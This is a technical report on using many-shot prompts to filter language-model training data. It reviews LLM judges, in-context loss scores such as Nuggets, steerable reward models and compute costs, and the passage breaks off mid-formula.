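# Many-shot in-context learning for filtering training data, and how far a model's judgements of example quality can be trusted

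## What does it mean to filter training data with examples in a prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, typically an instruction paired with a good response. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and bad examples make both stages less effective. Web text is full of advertisements and broken pages, and fine-tuning sets contain wrong answers.

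Filtering training data means deciding which examples a model will train on. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every selection method into a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide whether to keep the example (if it scores above 0.9, say). The utility function is the hard part, since the mechanism is usually trivial. This report is about using a language model as the utility function, with worked examples in its prompt. A candidate is a possible training example that the filter will keep or reject, and the target model is the model that will train on the examples kept.

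### Loss, prompts and the context window

Much of the subject rests on one quantity. A model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicted it. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gave to the token that actually came next. If every token had probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at probability 0.5 it is about 0.69. Training consists of nudging $\theta$ so that the loss on the training examples falls.

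A text can also become easier to predict with no training at all, if something useful stands in front of it. With a prompt $c$ before the text, the loss is

$$L(x \mid c) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

which, averaged over a set of texts, is the form that Wen and Mou (2026), in *ICLHerd*, use to compare sets of training data. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$. In-context learning changes only $c$: the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and the weights stay as they were. Each worked example in the prompt is a demonstration, or shot. Five English sentences with their Kurdish translations, followed by a sixth English sentence on its own, will get a translation of the sixth out of a capable model.

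The number of demonstrations that fit in a prompt depends on the context window, the maximum length of text a model can take in at once. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for about two dozen translation pairs at roughly 85 tokens each, or about five news articles with summaries. Few-shot prompting, with one to ten demonstrations, was therefore the norm for years. By early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, which made it easy to try many-shot prompting, with tens to thousands of demonstrations.

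### What many demonstrations do

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues tested prompts with up to 8,192 demonstrations on a wide range of tasks. Earlier work had reached 2,000, but with a custom model of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so many-shot work on large models more or less starts with this paper. On translation from English to Bemba, 997 demonstrations raised the score by 15.3 points over a single demonstration, close to what fine-tuning on the same pairs achieved. When the researchers repeated the same 25 pairs until the prompt held 1,000, the score hardly changed, so the gain on this task came from new information rather than the length of the prompt.

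In the experiment most suggestive for filtering, Agarwal and colleagues rotated the sentiment labels on sentences of financial news, so that negative sentences were labelled "neutral", neutral ones "positive" and positive ones "negative". With few demonstrations, the model had trouble applying the new meanings. As the number grew towards 2,048, its accuracy approached the level it had with the normal labels. This is at least some evidence that enough demonstrations can teach a model a standard that differs from its usual judgements of quality, which filtering often requires.

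Adding demonstrations did not always improve Gemini 1.5 Pro's results. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, peaked at about 125 demonstrations with human-written solutions and then declined. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell between 125 and 250 demonstrations. Summaries of BBC articles got worse beyond 50, and the model began to include invented dates and times. The researchers could not fully explain the declines. The model and its accuracy figures are long out of date, but the declines are a reason not to assume that a longer prompt makes a safer filter.

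Good demonstrations are expensive if experts must write them, and two of the paper's methods are meant to avoid that expense. In Reinforced ICL (in-context learning), the model writes its own demonstrations. It produces several chains of reasoning for each of a set of problems with known final answers. The researchers then use the chains that end in the correct answer as demonstrations. On MATH, these beat human-written solutions by about five points. Performance levelled off at around 25 demonstrations and did not drop markedly as more were added. On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, Reinforced ICL reached 83%, against 72.1% for the standard prompt with three human-written demonstrations.

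Reinforced ICL is already a data filter. It has a pool of candidates, a utility function (1 if the final answer matches the key, 0 if not) and a rule for which candidates to keep, although the examples it keeps go into a prompt and no model trains on them. Its great strength is that the judgement comes from outside the model. But the judgement is incomplete, because wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. Agarwal and colleagues chose their eight puzzle tasks from a set of 23 partly because a lucky guess was unlikely on them. The larger limitation is that most training data has no answer key. A polite email or a web page about soil has no correct final answer to check against, so the filter has to rely on a model's judgement.

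Unsupervised ICL goes further and removes the solutions. The prompt holds a long list of unsolved problems, followed by an instruction or a few solved examples that fix the output format. This worked as well as problems with solutions, or better, on MATH. It failed on translation into Kurdish, as one would expect, because a list of English sentences gives the model no examples of Kurdish. The suggested explanation is that the prompt helps the model locate a skill it already has. If that is right, then when a many-shot filter judges solutions better after seeing a hundred graded ones, the grades may not be what helped.

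### Three things called quality

Papers on filtering use the word "quality" for at least three different properties, which causes a good deal of confusion. Suppose the candidate is a solution to the problem of finding the last digit of 7^100. It reasons that the last digits of powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and that 100 is divisible by 4, so the answer is 1.

The example's rated quality, meaning how good people or a judge say it is, should be high because the solution is correct, short and clear. Its fit to the target domain depends on what the developer wants the model to do. It fits competition number theory fairly well, though it is a little easy, and doesn't fit translation into Kurdish at all. Its training value is how much training on it would improve the target model on a stated test. If that model already solves every problem of this type, the training value is about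 zero, however elegant the solution. For a small model that has not been trained on the trick, the training value may be considerable, even though the rating and the fit are the same.

Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this distinction in *DataPrep-Bench*. They define quality as training value, and they measured it directly by fine-tuning three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of a pool of public datasets in six domains. They then tested how well 18 metrics that take little compute, none of them a many-shot prompt, predicted the results. A measure of fit, the statistical distance between a dataset and a reference set from the same domain, had the strongest correlation in four of the six domains. In finance and law its correlation was weak, as were those of the other metrics on average. The correlations for several quality scorers changed sign between settings,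 so in some settings a developer who followed the score would have picked the worse data. The study had a small sample of eight to 14 datasets per domain, and it scored whole datasets, which is easier than judging single examples.

Fit also differs from training value. A common filter trains a small classifier to recognise text that resembles a "high-quality" reference set, then keeps the web pages with the best scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that models trained on the filtered pages can outperform models trained on the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come from resemblance to the reference set.

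### Asking for a verdict, or computing a score

Filters that use a prompt come in two families. One asks a judge, a model that states a rating or verdict on a text. With $G(x)$ for the judge's rating of candidate $x$ and $\tau$ for a threshold, the filter keeps

$$S = \{x : G(x) \ge \tau\}$$

The prompt may contain only instructions, a handful of graded examples, or, with some recent judges, a great many. The judge then rates the quality of the training data, but its ratings may not indicate how useful the data is for training, even when the judge is confident.

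The other family asks for no opinion. It computes an in-context score, a number derived from how a prompt changes the model's losses or answers. In one version, the developer takes a set of test questions with answers, $D$, and measures the average loss on the answers with and without the candidate in the prompt:

$$s(x) = L(D) - L(D \mid x)$$

A positive score means that the candidate made the answers easier to predict. Another version reverses this by putting a trusted set (a small collection of examples assumed to be good) in the prompt and measuring the model's loss on the candidate. Such scores seem closer to training value than a verdict is, because they measure an effect on the model. They still depend on the assumption that what helps in a prompt also helps in training. A theoretical argument supports this assumption, but the evidence is mixed.

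Results from Agarwal and colleagues are a reason for caution about losses in particular. Accuracy on MATH and GPQA fell after 125 demonstrations, but the loss on the correct solutions did not rise to match. On a set of grade-school problems, accuracy kept improving while the loss barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a problem usually has many correct solutions, so the loss on one of them gives little idea of whether the model can find any. A candidate example could therefore lower the loss just by teaching the model the answer key's writing style. This objection is much stronger for long worked reasoning than for short factual answers.

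### What developers have done so far

The filters that made this approach popular had no examples in their prompts. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate 52,002 instruction-response pairs for accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Models fine-tuned on those 9,229 gave better responses than models fine-tuned on all the pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge, but did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a pretraining dataset for which Llama-3-70B scored 460,000 web pages for educational value against written criteria. A small classifier trained to predict those scores then cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 37% on MMLU, up from 33% without the filtering.

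Published pipelines still look much like this. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the original FineWeb-Edu prompt and adds only information about the language. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses the same prompt, plus two new ones, to have Llama-3.3-70B score 500,000 German pages, and again trains small models to apply the scores at scale. For fine-tuning data, *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a legal model, has a judge score each example from 1 to 10 on several dimensions and discards any with a score below 7. The leading laboratories' methods are harder to determine. Wen and Mou note that even the frontier models with downloadable weights come without a public training recipe.

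Filtering can raise a model's average score while lowering its scores on some tests. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), strict filtering removed 44.9% of a fine-tuning set and raised the mean over six tests from 67.78 to 68.83. Scores rose on three tests and fell on the other three, including a six-point drop on one of the coding tests. BIG-Bench Hard rose ten points, while the mean of the other five tests fell from 69.6 to 68.9.

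Very few studies filter training data with a many-shot prompt. The computation required is probably a large part of the reason. Rating 460,000 pages with an 85,000-token prompt would require processing about 39 billion tokens of demonstrations. Developers can store the model's computation on the prompt and reuse it, but Agarwal and colleagues found that running time still grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations once the prompt was long. The closest they came to this kind of filtering was a checker for maths solutions written as code, with up to 512 graded solutions in the prompt, but they did not train a model on the solutions it selected.

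Studies that do train a model tend to use few demonstrations. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) scores each candidate by how much it helps with other tasks when used as a single demonstration, and fine-tuning on the best tenth of the data matched or beat training on all of it. Wen and Mou put as many selected examples into one prompt as a token budget allows, though they don't state the number. They use the resulting loss to compare whole selections, because scoring candidates one at a time was too noisy and took too much computation. Across six selection methods, the ranking by prompt agreed perfectly with the ranking after fine-tuning on grade-school maths, and almost perfectly on multilingual question answering. This is a small test, but one of the few that check a prompt of several examples against the training it is supposed to predict.

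## Does a judge grade better after seeing many graded examples?

Most judges work from written instructions alone, such as a request for a rating from 1 to 10 and a list of qualities to consider. These instructions don't show what separates a 7 from an 8, and even a description of every grade will miss many of the cases in a large pool of candidates. Graded examples are an alternative, and a long context window has room for a hundred or more.

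Graded examples seem to make a judge's ratings steadier. Whether they also make the ratings more accurate probably depends on where the example grades came from. The main study can't show whether accuracy improves, because the judge itself graded the examples.

### Two many-shot prompts for a judge

Song, Zheng and Luo (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help Long-Context LLM Judges?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They used answers written by Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, because they wanted answers of uneven quality and didn't want GPT-4o to grade its own work.

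GPT-4o first rated the answers to the whole GSM8K test set twice, with no demonstrations. Nearly half of the ratings changed the second time. Asking for the explanation before or after the rating made little difference. These changes harm a filter when they cross its threshold. If the threshold is 7, a candidate whose rating moves between 9 and 10 stays in the training set either way, but one whose rating moves between 6 and 7 is kept or dropped by chance.

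The researchers then wrote two many-shot prompts, called Many-Shot with Reference and Many-Shot without Reference in the current version of the paper. Earlier versions called them Reinforced ICL and Unsupervised ICL, after the two methods by Agarwal and colleagues that the prompts adapt.

In Many-Shot with Reference, each demonstration contains the full grading instructions, a question, a response and an evaluation. The instructions ask for a rating based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The evaluation is a short structured record that gives the rating and then the reason for it. For example, a demonstration might contain a problem about a baker who makes 36 rolls and sells 20, a response that subtracts to get 16, a rating of 9, and an explanation that the response is correct and clear but gives little detail. After the last demonstration, the prompt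 repeats the instructions and presents the candidate, and GPT-4o writes the evaluation.

In this prompt, "reference" means an evaluation that GPT-4o wrote earlier without demonstrations, although the word usually means a correct answer.

The Many-Shot without Reference prompt starts with a line introducing similar problems, then lists many questions and responses without evaluations. A few graded demonstrations follow (four in the published template), and then the candidate. Comparing the two prompts tests whether the grades matter or whether seeing many similar answers is enough.

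The many-shot tests covered the first 200 problems of the GSM8K test set, with the number of demonstrations doubling from 1 to 128. The revised version also refers to results with 256 and 512. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random from the GSM8K training problems, with a new selection for each test item. Each larger prompt contained all the demonstrations in the smaller ones. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

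### Steadier ratings

GPT-4o repeated its own ratings more often as it was shown more graded demonstrations. Adding ungraded demonstrations made almost no difference, and consistency under that prompt depended on the few graded demonstrations at the end. The grades therefore mattered, at least for consistency, whereas on the competition maths of Agarwal and colleagues, a list of unsolved problems had helped as much as a list of solved ones. Song and colleagues suggest that an ungraded list works poorly for grading because every item sets the same task with the same instructions, and only the question and response differ.

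They also argue that a judge doesn't need to be entirely accurate, which would be hard to achieve anyway, as long as its results are highly consistent. For a filter this is hard to accept. The judge's rating of a candidate $x$ has three parts:

$$G(x) = q(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q(x)$ is the rating that $x$ deserves under the developer's standard, $b(x)$ is the judge's systematic error on $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that changes from run to run. Repeating the rating reveals only $\varepsilon$. If the judge gives rating $r$ with probability $p_r(x)$, the chance that two independent runs agree is

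$$C(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{10} p_r(x)^2$$

A judge that is equally likely to give a solution 8 or 9 will give the same score twice half the time, which is close to the rate Song and colleagues found without demonstrations. If demonstrations raise the probability of a 9 to 0.9, agreement rises to 0.82. Both figures would be the same if the solution were wrong and should have scored 2.

The gain in consistency could also come from the judge learning which grade is most common, without judging any better. Llama-3-70B solves most grade-school problems, so most of the grades in the prompt were presumably high and close together. The balance of grades in a prompt has other effects too, but a simple control would be to shuffle the grades among the responses, so that they carry no information about individual answers, and measure how much of the consistency remains.

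### A judge that learns from its own grades

To test whether the more consistent evaluations were also better, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o two evaluations of the same answer, one written with demonstrations and one without, and asked which was better, with ties allowed. GPT-4o preferred the evaluations written with demonstrations, and its preference grew as the number of demonstrations increased. It kept growing after consistency had stopped improving, at 64 and 128 demonstrations in the first version of the paper and at 256 and 512 in the revised one.

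Judges that compare two texts often favour the text in one position regardless of quality, so the researchers also ran the comparison with the order reversed. The many-shot evaluations won clearly in the original order, but began to win in the reversed order only as the number of demonstrations grew.

They then found a less familiar problem, which they call symbol bias. The prompt labels the two texts A and B, and swapping the letters without moving the texts also changed the results. When they combined the results from all four arrangements of position and letter, the many-shot evaluations still performed better.

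Song and colleagues first suggested that position bias might really be symbol bias, a preference for certain option letters. In their revised version, which tests three models, the letter mattered more for GPT-4o, but position mattered more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tended to choose the later option. A filter that compares candidates in pairs would need four calls per pair to cancel both effects.

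These controls address positions and letters, but not the larger problem that GPT-4o is used at every stage. It wrote the grades in the demonstrations, evaluated the new answers with those grades in its prompt, and judged whether the result was an improvement. If GPT-4o overrates long solutions, the demonstrations will contain inflated grades for them, the new ratings will be inflated too, and the final comparison may well favour those ratings. The comparison also included written reasons, so a rating with a fuller reason can win even if it is no more correct.

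GSM8K has an answer key, so the researchers could easily have checked whether the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better with demonstrations than without. They reported neither this check nor a comparison with human ratings.

Song and colleagues defend the method by comparing it to weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. In that work, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than the weaker model. The many zero-shot grades in the judge's prompt correspond to the weak labels. The comparison has some merit, because a hundred noisy grades carry more information about a standard than one does, and their random errors can cancel. Errors the grades share can't cancel, though, and could spread further if a developer used the new grades as the next round's demonstrations. Burns and colleagues also knew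 that the strong model was more accurate because they measured both models against correct labels, whereas Song and colleagues have no equivalent measurement.

### Demonstrations with correct labels

The solution checker that Agarwal and colleagues built avoids the circle. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote Python solutions to GSM8K training problems, and the researchers labelled each one by whether it was actually correct. A demonstration consisted of the problem, the solution, a question asking whether the solution is correct, and the word Yes or No. For a new solution, they took the model's raw scores for the two possible next words, $L_{\text{Yes}}$ and $L_{\text{No}}$, and turned them into a probability:

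$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{L_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{L_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{L_{\text{No}}}}$$

The test used 200 problems with four solutions each. A solution picked at random was correct 77.25% of the time. A perfect checker would have reached 90%, because 90% of the problems had at least one correct solution. With 16 or more demonstrations, picking the solution with the highest probability of Yes did significantly better than picking at random. With 128, accuracy was about five points higher than with a few-shot prompt, but still well below 90%. Beyond some point, more demonstrations made the checker slightly worse.

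This is direct evidence that many graded examples can make a judge more accurate, since neither the labels nor the test relied on a model's opinion. However, it is a small proof of concept, and choosing the best of four solutions to one problem is easier than filtering, which needs scores that are comparable across problems. In the published chart, the average probability of Yes for correct solutions never gets much above 0.5, so a developer who kept only solutions scoring above 0.5 would have lost many correct ones. The gap between correct and incorrect solutions widened up to 256 demonstrations, so a lower threshold might have worked, but the developer would have needed more labelled solutions to find it.

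The labelled failures may have been essential. In another experiment, on competition problems, Agarwal and colleagues put up to 500 model-written solutions in the prompt without Yes or No labels and measured the loss on new solutions. The gap in loss between correct and incorrect solutions followed no particular pattern. The tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but unlabelled solutions may show a model what a solution looks like without showing what makes one wrong.

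*Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with human labels on a different task, named-entity recognition, in which a system marks the people, places, organisations and other named things in a sentence. The researchers put 100 human-labelled sentences in a prompt and had DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, label 2,000 more, half of them similar to those in the prompt and half random. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels.

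The results below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed entities and false ones, averaged over five subject areas.

| Method | Human-labelled demonstrations | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model labels the test sentences directly | 0 | 62.2 |
| Large model labels the test sentences directly | 100 | 79.4 |
| BERT trained on the large model's labels | 100 | 83.0 |
| The same, after the large model corrects its labels | 100 | 84.8 |

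The corrections covered the half of the sentences that the large model had been least confident about. Three more prompts were used to find false entities, missing entities and entities of the wrong type.

Here the many-shot prompt did improve a trained model, and human labels provided both the standard and the test. In two subject areas, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 300. BERT's accuracy rose steeply until about 75 to 100 and then flattened. BERT also ended up more accurate than the large model that had labelled its training data, presumably because some random labelling errors cancelled out over 2,000 sentences. Song and colleagues would need a result like this for their comparison with weak-to-strong generalisation.

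The implications for filtering are limited. Zhang and colleagues labelled sentences but did not discard any. Entity labels also have fairly definite right answers once the annotation rules are fixed, which quality ratings lack even if people supply the ratings in the prompt. Demonstrations also did not make up for a less capable labeller. With the same procedure, labels from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 produced a much worse BERT model than labels from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

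Zhang and colleagues cite Song and colleagues as finding that many-shot prompts, especially with "reference answers", make evaluation more accurate, but this claim goes beyond what the experiment measured.

### One scored example

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested model-written grades against known answers on a small scale, with a single scored example in the prompt. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test of judges. Each question comes with four responses, one of which is the right choice. The judge rates each response separately from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the right one gets the highest rating, with no tie.

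For each question, the researchers picked another question at random, usually from the same category, and had GPT-5.4 rate a response to it once. They put that question, response and rating in the prompt as a reference. They did not train a model on any of the ratings.

| What the prompt contained | One rating per response | Mean of eight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 71.7% | 81.5% |
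| Plus a scored bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Plus one sentence on what matters in this category | 74.7% | 83.6% |

A scored good response raised accuracy only to 72.4%, whether or not the example came from the same category. The margins of error are about two points either way, so a gain this small is doubtful. With eight ratings averaged, the example added essentially nothing, while the one-sentence criterion still added two points.

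Lail and Markham interpret the successful techniques as ways to control noise, which corresponds to a smaller $\varepsilon$ in the earlier notation. Many of the judge's failures were ties. With one rating per response, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie, and averaging ratings cut this to 4.5%. After averaging, there is little left to gain from an example that makes the judge's scale more consistent.

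This raises the possibility that showing the judge 128 of GPT-4o's own grades may help no more than a few repeated ratings would, while using more compute. Lail and Markham's result doesn't establish this, because it used one example rather than 128. A fair test would compare the many-shot judge with an average of several zero-shot ratings, and score both against an answer key.

### Reward models that read demonstrations

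All of these judges are general-purpose models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model trained specifically to use examples. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, and developers use the scores to train other models. It usually learns one fixed standard from a large set of preferences. Hong and colleagues built theirs on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B and trained it with 1 to 16 preference demonstrations in the prompt, each consisting of a question, a preferred response and a rejected one.

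For each response the model produces two numbers, a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. For a pair of responses, 1 and 2, it combines them as

$$\mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2), \qquad \tau = \text{softplus}(s_1) + \text{softplus}(s_2) + 1$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and softplus makes any number positive. $\mu$ is the estimated probability that response 1 is better under the standard in the prompt, and $\tau$ measures how much evidence supports that estimate. During training, a penalty pulls the estimate towards complete uncertainty, and the pull weakens as the number of demonstrations grows. With the paper's preferred setting, the training loss on a pair is lowest at a probability of about 0.92 with one demonstration and about 0.99 with 16.

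On RM-Bench, which tests ordinary standards of quality using pairs of responses about chat, safety, code and maths, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. Most of the gain came from chat, where accuracy rose from 48.2% to 70.1%, while maths rose by only four points. With 64 demonstrations, the model did about as well as a conventional reward model (70.2%) and a version of Qwen3-4B given written instructions (70.3%), neither of which used any demonstrations.

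The advantage of judging from graded examples is that a developer can change the standard by changing the examples. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the demonstrations, the model followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of cases, even where this meant favouring harmful or dishonest responses. Conventional reward models did not improve when given the same demonstrations. This flexibility is attractive to a developer with an unusual standard, but the model will apply mistaken labels just as readily.

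Hong and colleagues also used the scores to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with only eight demonstrations, which were pairs of correct and incorrect maths reasoning. The model improved from 37.2% to 53.8% on 500 competition problems, compared with 50.4% when the rewards came from checking final answers and 51.4% when they came from a conventional reward model. A version with a stronger penalty towards uncertainty reached only 50.2%, so the advantage depends on getting that setting right. The scores were used to reward answers that the model wrote during training, which is a different task from sorting a fixed pool of candidates.

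### The cost of a long prompt

With 128 demonstrations, the graded prompts of Song and colleagues averaged 50,700 tokens, or about 400 per demonstration. At exactly 400 tokens each, repeating the 128 demonstrations for each of a million candidates would take about 51 billion tokens. The candidates and their instructions would add only 0.4 billion, assuming 400 tokens for each candidate with its instructions.

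Caching avoids most of this computation, provided that the demonstrations stay the same. In these models, the internal state at each token doesn't depend on later tokens. If every prompt begins with the same 51,200 tokens in the same order, the developer can compute their states once, store them, and process only the candidate each time. If a demonstration near the start changes, the developer has to recompute the states from that point on.

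| Method | Candidates judged | Tokens to process |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 1 million | 0.4 billion |
| 128 demonstrations, redrawn for each candidate | 1 million | 51.6 billion |
| 128 fixed demonstrations, cached | 1 million | 0.4 billion |
| 128 demonstrations, redrawn, on a sample only | 10,000 | 0.5 billion |

A cached prompt still takes more computation than one without demonstrations, because the model has to compare every token of the candidate with all the stored tokens. On the same assumptions, caching cuts the number of these comparisons by a factor of about 65, but leaves over 250 times as many as a prompt without demonstrations needs. The comparisons are only part of the total computation, but they explain the growth in running time that Agarwal and colleagues measured even with caching.

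Song and colleagues redrew their demonstrations for every item, which prevents caching. Choosing the most relevant demonstrations for each candidate, a common practice in few-shot work, also prevents it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, point out that the computation for such tailored prompts can grow with the square of the number of demonstrations, while for a fixed set it grows linearly. Most many-shot studies therefore draw one random set and reuse it. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the named-entity experiments, tailored demonstrations were better when there were few of them, but a fixed random set did about as well by 500 demonstrations.

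If a filter uses a fixed set of demonstrations, an unlucky selection that makes the judge too harsh on short answers will lower the scores of every short answer in the pool. Redrawing the demonstrations for each answer turns this systematic bias into random error.

Pretraining datasets have too many documents to grade each one with a many-shot prompt, even a cached one. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) note in *TBDFILTERING* that asking a large model about each document doesn't scale to billions of documents. With 128 uncached demonstrations in the prompt, grading one billion documents would require 51 trillion tokens. The usual solution is to train a small classifier on a large model's ratings of a sample, as was done for FineWeb-Edu.

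Busa-Fekete and colleagues replace the classifier with a tree of clusters that places documents on similar subjects close together. The large model rates a random sample from a cluster. The filter keeps the whole cluster if nearly all of the sample is good and discards it if nearly all of the sample is bad. Otherwise it splits the cluster and samples again. With $K$ final clusters and $N$ samples from each cluster examined, the process needs at most $2KN$ ratings. A thousand final clusters and 100 samples at a time would therefore need at most 200,000 ratings, however many documents there are. With 128 demonstrations in each prompt, that many ratings would use about 10 billion tokens without caching, which is affordable.

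The researchers used the FineWeb-Edu prompt, which has no demonstrations. They trained Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens of filtered text. These models scored higher on average across eight tests than models trained on randomly selected text. The researchers' mathematical guarantees cover agreement with the large model's ratings, not whether those ratings are good.

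Consistent ratings matter less in both designs than studies of single ratings suggest. A classifier trained on several hundred thousand ratings averages out much of their random error, and so does a sample of ratings from a cluster. The systematic error, $b(x)$, still passes through to the training set. A many-shot prompt that only made each rating more repeatable would therefore add little to either design. To help much, it would have to move the judge's standard closer to the developer's. The experiments that come closest to showing this used labels from an answer key or from people.

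## Can a candidate be scored by how much it helps the model answer other questions?

A developer can put a candidate in the prompt as a demonstration and measure whether the model then does better on other questions, instead of asking a judge to rate the candidate. If a worked problem about a discount makes the model more likely to answer a question about a restaurant tip correctly, the model has learned something from it, at least while it is in the prompt. Developers hope that training on the same example would help in the same way, partly because in-context learning has some mathematical resemblance to a step of training.

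Researchers have built several filters on this idea and trained models on the filtered data, which most studies of many-shot judges have not done. None of these filters is many-shot. Of the three main ones, Nuggets and CLIPPER use a single demonstration, and Data Whisperer uses five to fifteen. All three need correct answers to the questions that the demonstrations are meant to help answer.

### Nuggets: one candidate, many anchor tasks

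The most direct way to find an example's training value is to fine-tune a copy of the model on that example alone and test the copy. Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses written by an older OpenAI model, has 52,002 examples, so this would mean fine-tuning 52,002 models. Training on a single example is also unstable. *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fine-tuning with a one-shot prompt. Its method, Nuggets, starts from a fixed set of $m$ anchor tasks, each a question $q_j$ with an answer $a_j$. The paper uses 1,000 random examples from Alpaca itself as the anchor tasks.

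For each anchor task, they measured the model's loss on the answer, first with the question alone and then with the candidate $x$ in front of it:

$$z_j = -L(a_j \mid q_j), \qquad o_j(x) = -L(a_j \mid x, q_j)$$

With the sign reversed, the loss is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so higher is better. The model never writes an answer of its own. The candidate's golden score is the share of anchor tasks on which the second number is higher than the first:

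$$GS(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[o_j(x) > z_j\right]$$

Here is an invented example with five anchor tasks and two candidates, A and B.

| Anchor task | No demonstration | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −1.19 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.79 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −1.50 | −1.49 | −0.90 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| 5 | −1.10 | −1.60 | −1.11 |
| Golden score | | 0.8 | 0.6 |
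| Average change | | −0.09 | +0.32 |

Candidate A gets the higher golden score because it improves four tasks out of five, even though those improvements are tiny and it seriously harms the fifth. Candidate B greatly improves three tasks and does almost no harm on the others. Counting improvements prevents a single odd anchor task from dominating the score, but it discards most of the measured information, including the size of each change.

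Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, on subsets of Alpaca with different golden scores. They tested the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Golden score of the training examples | Number of examples | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
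| Any (all of Alpaca) | 52,002 | 25.43% | 396 |
| 0.5 or below | 9,542 | 10.96% | 241 |
| Above 0.5 | 42,460 | 26.06% | 413 |
| Above 0.8 | 7,525 | 32.48% | 519 |
| Above 0.85 | 619 | 28.20% | 617 |

The low-scoring examples are the best evidence that the golden score measures something. There were more of them than examples scoring above 0.8, yet the model trained on them won only a third as often as the model trained on the higher-scoring group. Training on 619 examples also worked better than training on all 52,002, which is impressive.

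The last column makes the result harder to interpret, because models trained on high-scoring examples wrote longer responses and judges often prefer longer responses. The golden score may also favour long candidates, in which case the filter could be selecting for length and the judges rewarding it. These comparisons also lack a random subset of the same size, so they can't separate the benefit of good selection from the benefit of training on less of Alpaca.

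Li and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their suggestion that the golden score can serve as an absolute measure of data quality. Of the 52,002 Alpaca examples, 619 scored above 0.85 with LLaMA-7B as the scoring model, compared with 23,147 with Mistral-7B, so a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. With Mistral-7B, all but 78 examples scored above 0.5. Almost any demonstration seems to have helped that model on most anchor tasks, perhaps by showing it the format of an answer.

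The support for the claim came from Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs the same questions with answers by GPT-4. Far more of its examples scored highly, and a model trained on those above 0.85 reached a win rate of 72.05%. But the researchers drew the anchor tasks from the dataset they were scoring, so the anchor answers changed along with the candidates.

### Keeping the size of the gain

The obvious repair is to average the gains instead of counting them. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RICo*, did this and also dealt with length. They point out that a model's predictions tend to improve after a longer prompt, even when the extra text is uninformative. So they compared each candidate with a string of random text of the same length, $x_{\text{rand}}$. Their score for candidate $x$ on anchor task $j$ is

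$$r_j(x) = \frac{P_j(x_{\text{rand}}) - P_j(x)}{P_j + \epsilon}$$

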